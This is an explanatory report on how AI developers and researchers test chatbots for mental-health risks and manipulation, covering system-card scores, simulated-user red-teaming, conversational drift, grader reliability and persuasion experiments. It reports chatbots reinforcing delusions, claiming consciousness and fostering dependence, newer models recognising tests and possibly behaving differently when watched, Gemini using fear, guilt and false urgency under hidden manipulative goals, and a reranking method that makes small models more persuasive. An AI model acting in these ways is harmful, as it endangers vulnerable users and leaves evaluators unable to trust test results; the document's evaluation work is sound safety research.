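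Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clear-risk requests, Sonnet 4.5 to 98.7% and Haiku 4.5 to 99.3%, compared with 97.2% for the older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of harmless requests, while Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1 refused none. These scores are not evidence that Claude is safer than ChatGPT, because OpenAI chose test conversations that its models tended to fail.

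Anthropic also tests conversations with several turns. The mental-health chapter of one of its recent system cards has separate headings for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating, but none for delusions or emotional reliance. OpenAI's two newer sets therefore have no obvious counterpart there.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the mental-health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic had called Opus 5's wellbeing results comparable to those of Opus 4.8, though Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable in harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a dangerous behaviour less dangerous.

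A series of such comparisons can hide a slow decline. If each model scored one point below the last, every result might count as comparable, yet the score would fall five points over five releases. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi raises a similar worry about Anthropic's arguments on AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, which also describe each model by how it differs from the one before. Setting a fixed minimum score, or comparing every new model with the same older one, would reveal the decline.

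### Whether a bad score stops a release

A rule that no model may do worse than its predecessor would have allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra and probably Claude Opus 5.5. It would have blocked GPT-5.1 Instant, as well as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model that Anthropic released in 2026 even though they handled conversations about suicide and self-harm worse in some respects than their predecessor.

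Anthropic says it largely dealt with those problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. That may be a reasonable fix for claude.ai users, but a company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model writes its own system prompt, and its users would not benefit unless the company copied Anthropic's wording. A safety case that relied on the prompt would have to state that it covers only claude.ai.

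Scores slipped again in November 2026, when, according to thezvi, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did noticeably worse on some of Anthropic's safeguard tests, although most scores remained very high. The blogger was not worried, and suspected that the model was often right and the grading standard wrong. That is possible, because clinicians often disagree. But if a developer can decide that the standard was at fault after seeing a low score, it has no real pass mark. The developer could ask clinicians to review the failed replies without telling them which model wrote each one, and publish their decisions.

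OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The article is about highly capable models that are hard to control and does not mention distress tests. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and six days after that began offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT.

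The newest models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and partly addresses the problem with outside testing, reviews of internal transcripts and studies of the model's inner workings. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra likewise showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

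These findings concern testing in general, so they don't show how much recognising a test inflates scores on distress. Artificial requests like Anthropic's are probably easier to recognise as tests than conversations drawn from real use. Either company could check by giving a model both kinds of prompt, matched for subject and severity, and comparing how often it fails on each.

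## Red-teaming with simulated users over long conversations

Most scores in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards come from prepared conversations or single requests. Researchers can learn more about long conversations by having a simulated user talk with the chatbot, usually for 10 to 20 turns and occasionally for more than 100. A turn is normally one user message and the chatbot's reply.

The tester starts with a persona, which sets out who the user is, what is wrong and what they want from the chatbot. Clinicians or published case reports supply the details. One persona might be a woman who has hardly slept for three nights and is certain her business idea cannot fail. She first asks for help with a resignation letter. If the chatbot simply writes it, she mentions putting her savings into the business. If it asks about her sleep, she says she has never felt better. A grader then scores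 each reply against a written standard. Any reply that helps with the plan and ignores the signs of mania might lose points. Clinicians score some of the same replies to check the grader.

### One protocol from start to finish

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, from the MIT Media Lab, started with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 recorded what the chatbot had done in each case and what happened to the user. It then adapted each case to 24 kinds of user (four age groups, two genders and three income levels), with five versions for each kind, producing 2,160 scenarios.

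GPT-5 also wrote all the users' messages in advance, following clinical models of how each condition progresses. Each conversation opens with one or two ordinary messages, followed by three to five for each stage of the condition. In one addiction scenario, a young girl called Mia starts by chatting about her puppy. Later she calls the chatbot her secret best friend, hides it from her teacher and is late for ballet because she prefers its company. In the last stage she panics when it stops answering.

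The researchers sent these messages one at a time to GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B and Sao10K Euryale, a community-made model popular for companionship and role-play. Each model received the whole conversation so far but no system prompt. This produced 8,640 conversations averaging about 18 turns. GPT-5-mini then graded every reply after the opening messages on whether it made further harm more likely, less likely or neither.

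The grader judged that 37% of replies made matters worse. Averaged over the six conditions, 87% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, compared with 26% of Euryale's. GPT-5's results are also evidence that models miss early signs of trouble, which were still indirect in the first two of the four stages. 21% of its replies made things worse in the first stage, compared with 7% in the fourth. The researchers stress that 55% of all harmful replies came in the first two stages, but this is weaker evidence because about half would be expected there anyway.

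Because the user's messages were fixed, the chatbot could not influence the user, and Mia's next message would have been the same even if a reply had persuaded her to talk to her mother. The grader saw a description of the scenario, including the expected bad outcome, but none of the earlier conversation. Seeing that outcome may have made harmless replies look worse. The grader also rated refusals inconsistently. It rated a bare "I can't help with that" as neutral in one homicide scenario, but a group of 810 replies it rated harmful consisted mostly of such refusals. Context may explain some of this inconsistency, but the researchers did not compare the grader's ratings with clinicians' ratings, and they recommend that future studies do so.

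### Tests for companionship, delusions and suicide risk

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used single prompts to test whether a model encourages companionship or maintains boundaries. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated user that reacts to the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 users, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan. It was told to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply.

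In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played the user instead. The character, "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, talked with GPT-5 Instant for 116 turns and became convinced that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot took the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then sent five models new messages from Lee, preceded by none, part or all of this transcript, with the chatbot's replies presented as the model's own. In one message, Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication.

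| Test | Size | Models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaffee and colleagues | 368 single prompts | Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini, Claude-4 | All four encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 810 conversations of up to 10 turns | Nine from five companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | Concerning behaviour was widespread and increased during conversations, though newer models mostly did better |
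| Nicholls and colleagues | 200 replies, after 0, 50 or 116 turns | GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Instant | The first three often reinforced the delusion, and the other two mostly resisted it |

The newest model in the table came out in December 2025, so these results are a poor guide to choosing a chatbot today, but they show how quickly a general conclusion can go out of date. *The Psychogenic Machine*, which introduced the psychosis-bench test, concluded in September 2025 that all current language models could reinforce delusions. Nicholls and colleagues collected their data three months later and found two models that mostly resisted, although they used a different scenario.

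*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. One model plays users who differ in background, risk factors and how openly they disclose their thoughts, and a second model grades the conversations using a marking guide written by clinicians. The mental-health company Spring Health announced in *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) that the test had exposed weaknesses. Its own staff developed the test, so independent confirmation would be useful.

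### Drift

A chatbot drifts when it responds well to a first disclosure but gives in later in the conversation. When Lee asked about consciousness with no prior conversation, GPT-4o denied being conscious. Given the full transcript, it called itself "an emergent mind". GPT-4o's average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's score for questioning the delusion fell from 1.75 to 0.25 over the first 50 turns.

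A single-prompt test measures only how a chatbot replies to an opening message. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful reply on the first turn, and that this chance rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further turn. Testers who send only opening messages will see about one harmful reply per thousand messages, but about 73% of 50-turn conversations will contain at least one. If the chance stayed at 0.1% on every turn, about 5% would.

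Chatbots drift partly because language models adapt to the text of the conversation so far. Late in a conversation with someone like Lee, most of that text concerns the delusion, and the chatbot wrote much of it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that chatbots' consistency with their own earlier replies did more to sustain delusional content than either their influence on the user or the user's influence on them. Aquilina and colleagues, who ran 4,200 conversations, hypothesize that each false premise a chatbot leaves unchallenged makes it harder for the chatbot to step in when a crisis comes. If they are right, making models less flattering will not be enough to stop drift, and testers should record when a chatbot first accepts a false premise as well as when it first gives dangerous advice.

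Transcripts from real users also contain signs of drift. *DelusionEval* (2026) used such transcripts to create 677 conversation histories for testing models, and reports that longer histories increased several behaviours associated with delusional spirals. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) analysed 705 conversations from the same project and found that a reply was 7.3 times as likely as usual to reinforce attachment when the previous reply had done so. This does not prove that one such reply causes the next, because some users may invite attachment throughout a conversation and others never do.

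Some models become safer as a conversation goes on. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns of Lee's transcript, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79. With no history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated a delusion as a metaphor, but after 50 turns it treated what Lee had written as evidence that he was unwell. A single-prompt test would have overestimated GPT-4o's safety and underestimated GPT-5.2's.

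The design of a test also affects how much drift researchers find. Weilnhammer and colleagues saw concerning behaviour rise from turn to turn, fastest for users with mania or psychosis, whereas GPT-5 did better in the later stages of the MIT test. The MIT users became more explicit as their conditions progressed, which made the danger easier to recognise, and they never responded to what the chatbot wrote. Weilnhammer's simulated users kept looking for a weakness, so some of the rise may reflect growing pressure. Lee's transcript has a similar problem because it becomes more extreme as it gets longer. Researchers could separate the effect of length from that of escalating content by sending the same final message after 116 turns about a harmless topic such as gardening.

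Even 116 turns is short compared with some real delusional exchanges, which Nicholls and colleagues note can run to thousands of messages.

### Testing the product with its settings on

Neither the MIT researchers nor Nicholls and colleagues gave the tested models a system prompt. Companion apps normally do, and they may also give the model a name, a personality and a memory of what the user wrote last month.

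Giving a model a persona can reverse its reply. When Lee declared his love without any earlier conversation, Grok 4.1 Fast answered that it had no emotions. The researchers then tried a version of the message that called the model Anima and mentioned discoveries it and Lee had supposedly made together, and the model replied, "I choose you back." A test that used only the default persona would have missed this second reply.

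Participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. A test that starts every conversation with a blank memory is unrealistic for these users. Testers could hold a week of conversations as one simulated user with memory switched on, then open a new chat and compare the first reply with what a new account gets.

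Tests also need to include the product's own instructions and safeguards. Testing the model alone through the API leaves out features such as claude.ai's system prompt and ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations, which can make the product look better or worse than it is. Nicholls and colleagues cite research in which the API and the product gave different results, and in which one model's safety behaviour had reversed when researchers retested it two months later. The difference isn't always large. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), raters noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious both in ChatGPT and through the API. Developers should still test both versions, because comparing them shows how much of the product's safety depends on the safeguards around the model.

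The tests described here all used text, so a voice product needs its own. A speech system may mishear a mumbled disclosure, or shorten its spoken answer and leave out the crisis line. Hearing "I'm here for you" in a warm voice may also create a stronger bond than reading it.

Testing every combination of settings soon becomes expensive, since two options each for memory, persona, voice and system prompt already give 16 versions of the product. A sensible minimum would be to test the settings most users have, plus the most intimate combination a user can choose.

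### How realistic simulated users are

Two developers of a test for chatbots told Psychiatric Times (2026) that it is possible to simulate vulnerable patients and detect drift. The blogger epachesky is more sceptical and describes the method in *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail* as "AI talking to AI, then evaluated by AI". Epachesky also believed that Weilnhammer and colleagues had no clinicians evaluate the conversations, but 27 clinicians did so in the published version.

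Those clinicians rated the exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% clearly artificial. That is encouraging, but plausible exchanges do not necessarily make a plausible crisis. People in distress change the subject, disappear for two days or come back drunk at three in the morning, and a simulated user given a goal and ten turns has little opportunity to do any of that.

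Clinicians who reviewed VERA-MH's simulated users found them mostly realistic overall but only somewhat realistic in communication style, according to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). The users usually conveyed the intended level of suicide risk, but their openness about it exactly matched the instructions in only a minority of conversations. Most of the mismatches were by a single category. If a simulated user who is supposed to conceal suicidal thoughts admits to them, the test becomes much easier.

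A simulated user can write more naturally if it has a real person to copy. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), GPT-5 received samples of a person's writing and had to answer in that style, in no more than three sentences. Real transcripts like those in *DelusionEval* are more authentic, but the user in a transcript cannot react to a new model's replies. Testers could combine the two by replaying a real conversation up to a critical point and then letting a simulated user take over.

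A model that does well with simulated users may not do well with real ones. A developer could check this by ranking several of its released models on the simulated test and then on a sample of real conversations about the same problems. If the rankings differed, the simulation would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, however realistic it seemed.

### Whether graders agree with clinicians

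*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations. The grader's ratings matched theirs 60% of the time on how validating and collaborative the chatbot was, but only 41% of the time on how well it explored suicide risk, which matters more for safety. The clinicians agreed with one another only 36–48% of the time, depending on the question.

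Weilnhammer and colleagues found the same pattern. The correlation between the grader's ratings and a clinician's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The researchers conclude that the grader was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. This is a low standard, because a single clinician's rating was not very reliable. Its reliability was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. If clinicians' disagreements are random, averaging the ratings of k clinicians raises the reliability to

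0.31k / (1 + 0.31(k − 1))

With three clinicians the result is 0.57, and it takes nine to reach 0.80.

A more precise standard may help. Nicholls and colleagues used three human coders trained in psychology, who practised on 32 sample replies and revised the definitions before coding began. On the 40 replies that all three coded, their reliability was 0.86. Their task was also narrower than judging how concerning a reply was overall, because they looked for specific behaviours, such as adding new delusional content. But people who train together can learn the same mistakes, and these coders knew how much of Lee's transcript came before each reply, which may have influenced them.

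Some replies are hard to score under any standard. One rater in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* described GPT-5 redirecting the user and reinforcing the delusion in the same sentence. The written standard has to specify whether such a reply fails, or graders will score it differently.

Adding more language-model graders cannot replace clinicians. When Weilnhammer and colleagues compared graders from Anthropic and OpenAI, the graders' scores had a correlation of 0.91, far higher than clinicians' agreement with one another or the grader's agreement with clinicians. The two models may make the same mistakes. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) replaced INTIMA's single grader with three, each choosing between low, medium and high. All three gave different answers in only about 1.6% of cases, compared with 22% if they had chosen at random. However, the rate would also be low if most replies obviously deserved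 the same label.

A grader may also favour models from its own family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best in Weilnhammer and colleagues' test, at 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour, but Claude models had played the users and graded the replies. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. The researchers say this rules out family bias as the explanation for Claude's lead, because GPT-5, the next best model, had scored 3.02. But that score came from the test run by Claude models, and the researchers reran only Sonnet's test with GPT-5. To rule out the bias, they would have to test all nine models under both arrangements.

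### Models that recognise a test

Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was part of an audit. However, their grader could detect this only if the chatbot mentioned it, and they tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI mention more often that they may be in a test.

A model could behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. At the end of the full transcript, Nicholls and colleagues told each model that it was being tested and asked it to assess the conversation. Gemini 3 Pro admitted that it had missed signs of a mental-health crisis and reinforced the delusions, while GPT-4o defended its behaviour. Gemini could therefore identify faults it had not avoided while talking to Lee. But criticising a conversation is a different task from taking part in one, so the result does not show how much better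 Gemini would have behaved if it had known about the test from the start.

A model can also behave worse when it treats the user as fictional. Before some of Grok 4.1 Fast's most harmful replies, its reasoning included the observation that the user seemed to be role-playing, and it then played along without checking. The test overstated the danger if Grok would have taken a real user more seriously, but the same failure could occur with a person whose real delusion sounds like fiction.

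Testers could measure how much recognizing a test affects the model's behavior by running the same conversation in three versions: unchanged, with a hint that it is a test, and with details that make the user seem more likely to be real. If the failure rate barely changes, recognition matters less. If the hint makes the model much safer, the developer should assume that its ordinary test scores overstate its safety.

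### Clinicians and former patients as red-teamers

Human red-teamers are slow and, Weilnhammer and colleagues warn, may fall into stereotyped ways of attacking a chatbot. Automated tests can cover many more conversations and repeat them exactly. They can also adapt, which helps because, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out, fixed prompts lose their value once developers train on them. The article lists two Anthropic tools for such testing: Petri, which looks for failures, and Bloom, which measures them.

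People are most useful for finding problems that nobody has written into a persona. A psychiatrist knows that a patient with mania may seem charming and productive. Someone who has been suicidal may remember exactly how they hid it, which VERA-MH's simulated users portrayed least reliably. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024) collected such knowledge systematically by surveying people about harmful experiences with chatbots, building a list of psychological risks from their answers, and checking the list in workshops.

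Former patients can review personas, point out where a simulated user sounds false, or write the messages they would have sent, all without having to act out their worst week. Anyone who talks to the chatbot in character should have a clinician available and be free to stop without losing pay.

The transcript of Lee's conversations came from one researcher, with advice from psychiatrists, and covers one delusion. A developer could commission 20 more transcripts from clinicians and former patients on other problems, keep some out of training, and replay them on every new model with small variations.

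## Measuring manipulation and persuasion on human participants

Testing whether a chatbot succeeds in manipulating people requires human participants, because simulated users can show only that it tries. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a test of this kind on its Gemini 3 Pro model. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. The 10,101 participants were split between the United States (3,749), the UK (3,590) and India (2,762).

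### How DeepMind ran the experiments

Participants first recorded a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. For public policy, the scale measured support for a proposal, such as letting British police use live facial recognition in public places. For finance, participants split an imaginary £1,000, or a similar sum in dollars or rupees, between a steady fund and a risky one. For health, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

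The researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions. In the first, Gemini had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues. In the second, it had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Participants in the third condition read static cards, which also favoured one side, and never talked with Gemini. Each conversation had at least five exchanges.

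Participants then recorded their belief again. If Gemini or the cards argued against a participant's first position, the researchers counted a flip when the participant crossed the midpoint of 50. If the argument supported that position, they counted a strengthened belief when the participant moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 40 to 20. These cut-offs are easy to interpret but discard information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip and a move from 10 to 49 does not.

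Two tasks tested whether participants would act on their new belief. One asked for a commitment that involved no money, such as signing a petition or requesting a talk with a financial or health adviser. The other involved their bonus for taking part, and they could donate some of it to a campaign group, stake an extra £1 on their investment strategy, or give up part of it for a few days' supply of their chosen supplement.

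The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements. In the policy experiments, they barred participants from leaving the browser window, so nobody could look the groups up. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the pretence in a video and a written explanation, and participants had to take a quiz to show they had understood it.

### Effects on beliefs and behaviour

DeepMind reports its results as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 65% of eligible participants flipped when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, compared with 35% of those who read cards. The odds of flipping (the number who flipped divided by the number who did not) were about 1.87 and 0.54, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Odds ratios can sound more dramatic than the percentages behind them. Here the odds ratio is 3.44, although 65%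 is less than twice 35%.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate | Odds ratios against cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 and 2.10 |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 and 1.46 |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 and 3.44 |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 and 4.76 |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 and 1.42 |
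| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 and 1.04 |

Gemini changed behaviour less than it changed beliefs. In finance, 60–62% of those who talked with it staked their extra bonus, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In policy, 39–40% of those who talked with it signed the petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. The differences in donations to campaign groups, requests for financial advice and both health tasks were small enough to be due to chance.

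Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. That ranking depends heavily on the cards used for comparison. When Gemini was instructed to manipulate, a larger share of participants flipped in health than in policy, but the health cards worked unusually well, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They could have reduced it by adding a fourth group that received no arguments, to show how many participants change their answers anyway.

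On health topics, Gemini given only a hidden goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants in that condition rated its helpfulness at 2.71 out of 5, compared with 4.25 on policy topics. The researchers suspect that Gemini's health safeguards made its conversation stiff and repetitive. If so, the safeguards gave limited protection, because Gemini flipped 55% of participants when instructed to manipulate them.

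The differences between countries are harder to interpret. The study gives no odds ratios by country, only tests of whether outcomes differed. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while participants in the UK and the US differed from each other in five of the 12 listed. In policy and health, participants in India were more likely to commit themselves or spend money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

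These comparisons pooled the conditions, so they do not show whether Gemini was more or less persuasive in India. The results would look the same if people there were just more willing to sign a petition. To find out whether a British test applies in India, a developer should compare Gemini with the cards separately in each country, then compare the two effects.

### More manipulative cues, similar results

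DeepMind also counted manipulative cues in the policy conversations. A language-model grader looked for eight: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning an out-group were the most common.

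With simulated participants, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. The researchers attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated people converse. A developer relying on simulations alone would here have estimated a rate of manipulation more than twice the rate found with real people.

The counts depend on a grader that was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a harder set, made up mostly of replies that an earlier version of the grader had flagged. Human experts and laypeople also struggled with the hard cases. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to trust, but evaluators should not put much weight on a difference of one or two percentage points between models.

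Gemini used cues in more than three times as many replies when instructed to manipulate, yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two Gemini conditions. The share of participants who flipped was 49% in one and 46% in the other. The cues may still have had an effect, because with this number of participants the true difference could be as large as nine or ten percentage points, or slightly negative.

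Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on institutions. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

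These results show why propensity and efficacy cannot substitute for each other. If a developer trained a model to reduce the share of replies containing cues from 30.3% to 8.8%, there would be 71% fewer such replies, but the model might still change nearly as many minds. About 15% of participants donated in each Gemini condition, so a test that measured only donations would rate the two versions as equal, even though one used fear, shame or deception far more often.

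### From an odds ratio to a release decision

DeepMind wants experiments like these to inform its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy where it defines capabilities that could lead to severe harm. According to King, the company recently added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour through direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm.

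Neither King nor the study gives an odds ratio at which a model would reach that threshold. If DeepMind had set the limit at 4, for example, Gemini 3 Pro would have passed on flipped investments, with a ratio of 3.44, and failed on strengthened ones, with 4.76. Even the pass would be doubtful, because the 95% confidence interval for flipped investments extends to 4.51. Before seeing the results, a developer should decide which outcome counts and whether a model passes if the confidence interval includes the limit.

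A numerical limit would still need an argument connecting it to severe harm. Participants risked £1 in an experiment, whereas the threshold concerns what might happen if a fraudster or a government used the model on thousands of people. The argument would have to cover who could access the model, how many people they could reach and whether the effects would hold when someone's savings were at stake.

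DeepMind included some manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card and in a safety report dated November 2025. It published the rates of manipulative cues and the detailed results by subject and country only in the March paper. For about four months, outsiders could not examine evidence that the researchers consider essential to understanding the risk.

### The Oxford and AI Security Institute experiments

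Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities have run larger experiments on persuasion in general. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models, built on 17 base models, on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

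The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 percentage points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. The August 2024 version shifted it by 8.6 points, and GPT-4.5 by 10.5. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so OpenAI's later training probably accounts for the difference between them. An update to an existing model can therefore change its persuasive power as much as a new model would, and a developer that tests only new models will miss such changes.

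Model size mattered less. The researchers estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant, which many people worry will enable tailored propaganda, added only 0.4 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6.

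The researchers also made models more persuasive with a method that outsiders could copy. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a participant's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model picked the most promising. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Testing a freely downloadable model only in its original form may therefore underestimate how persuasive others could make it.

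A second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders by analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

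| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims but were only one point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

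AI stopped being more persuasive than coached debaters when researchers limited it to roughly their message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. The limits also reduced its factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. A developer could try shorter replies as a safeguard, but users would also get less information, and participants did report learning less.

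In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6p per person over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3p, more than three times as much. That multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but Claude's lead of 14.7p is well established.

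Most of these effects faded. Among participants in the first three studies who later returned, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. When participants in the donation study received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. One conversation with a stranger is weak evidence of how a companion chatbot affects a user who talks with it every night, and only longer trials can show whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

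### Why persuasive power does not show harm

Persuading someone to give another 21p to Save the Children does them no obvious harm, however good the AI is at it. The result shows that Claude has a capability a fraudulent charity could also use, but not that Claude would help one or that Claude's methods were unfair. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy. Some participants may have changed their minds because Gemini gave them good arguments.

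Accuracy helps to distinguish fair persuasion from unfair persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Lying did not explain why AI was persuasive, however. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people.

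Participants are poor judges of whether a chatbot has misled them. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the partner had lied. Participants felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones. An evaluation therefore has to check the claims themselves, because asking users whether they felt manipulated would miss much of the problem.

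Weak persuasion does not prove safety either, because an average can hide harm to a few people, as it can with user ratings. DeepMind's measure of strengthened beliefs comes closest to capturing how a chatbot reinforces a delusion, but the study used it on views about railways and investment funds. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing.

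For a release decision, the most useful comparison is often between the system and whatever the user would otherwise have used. A chatbot that persuades people to take a medicine might do harm if it replaces a doctor but good if it replaces a miracle-cure website. None of these experiments made this comparison, and it would be hard to make before release, but a developer can at least state which alternative it assumed in its safety case.

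### OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework

The Beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each on the same scale, from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion on 15 April 2025, nine days before the company began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

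Under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI stated that persuasion did not meet its criteria but did not specify which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

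The decision drew criticism. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), said OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Another objection is that OpenAI judged persuasion by its current harms, which are mostly ordinary and reversible, whereas a far more capable model might influence the officials or engineers who are supposed to control it.

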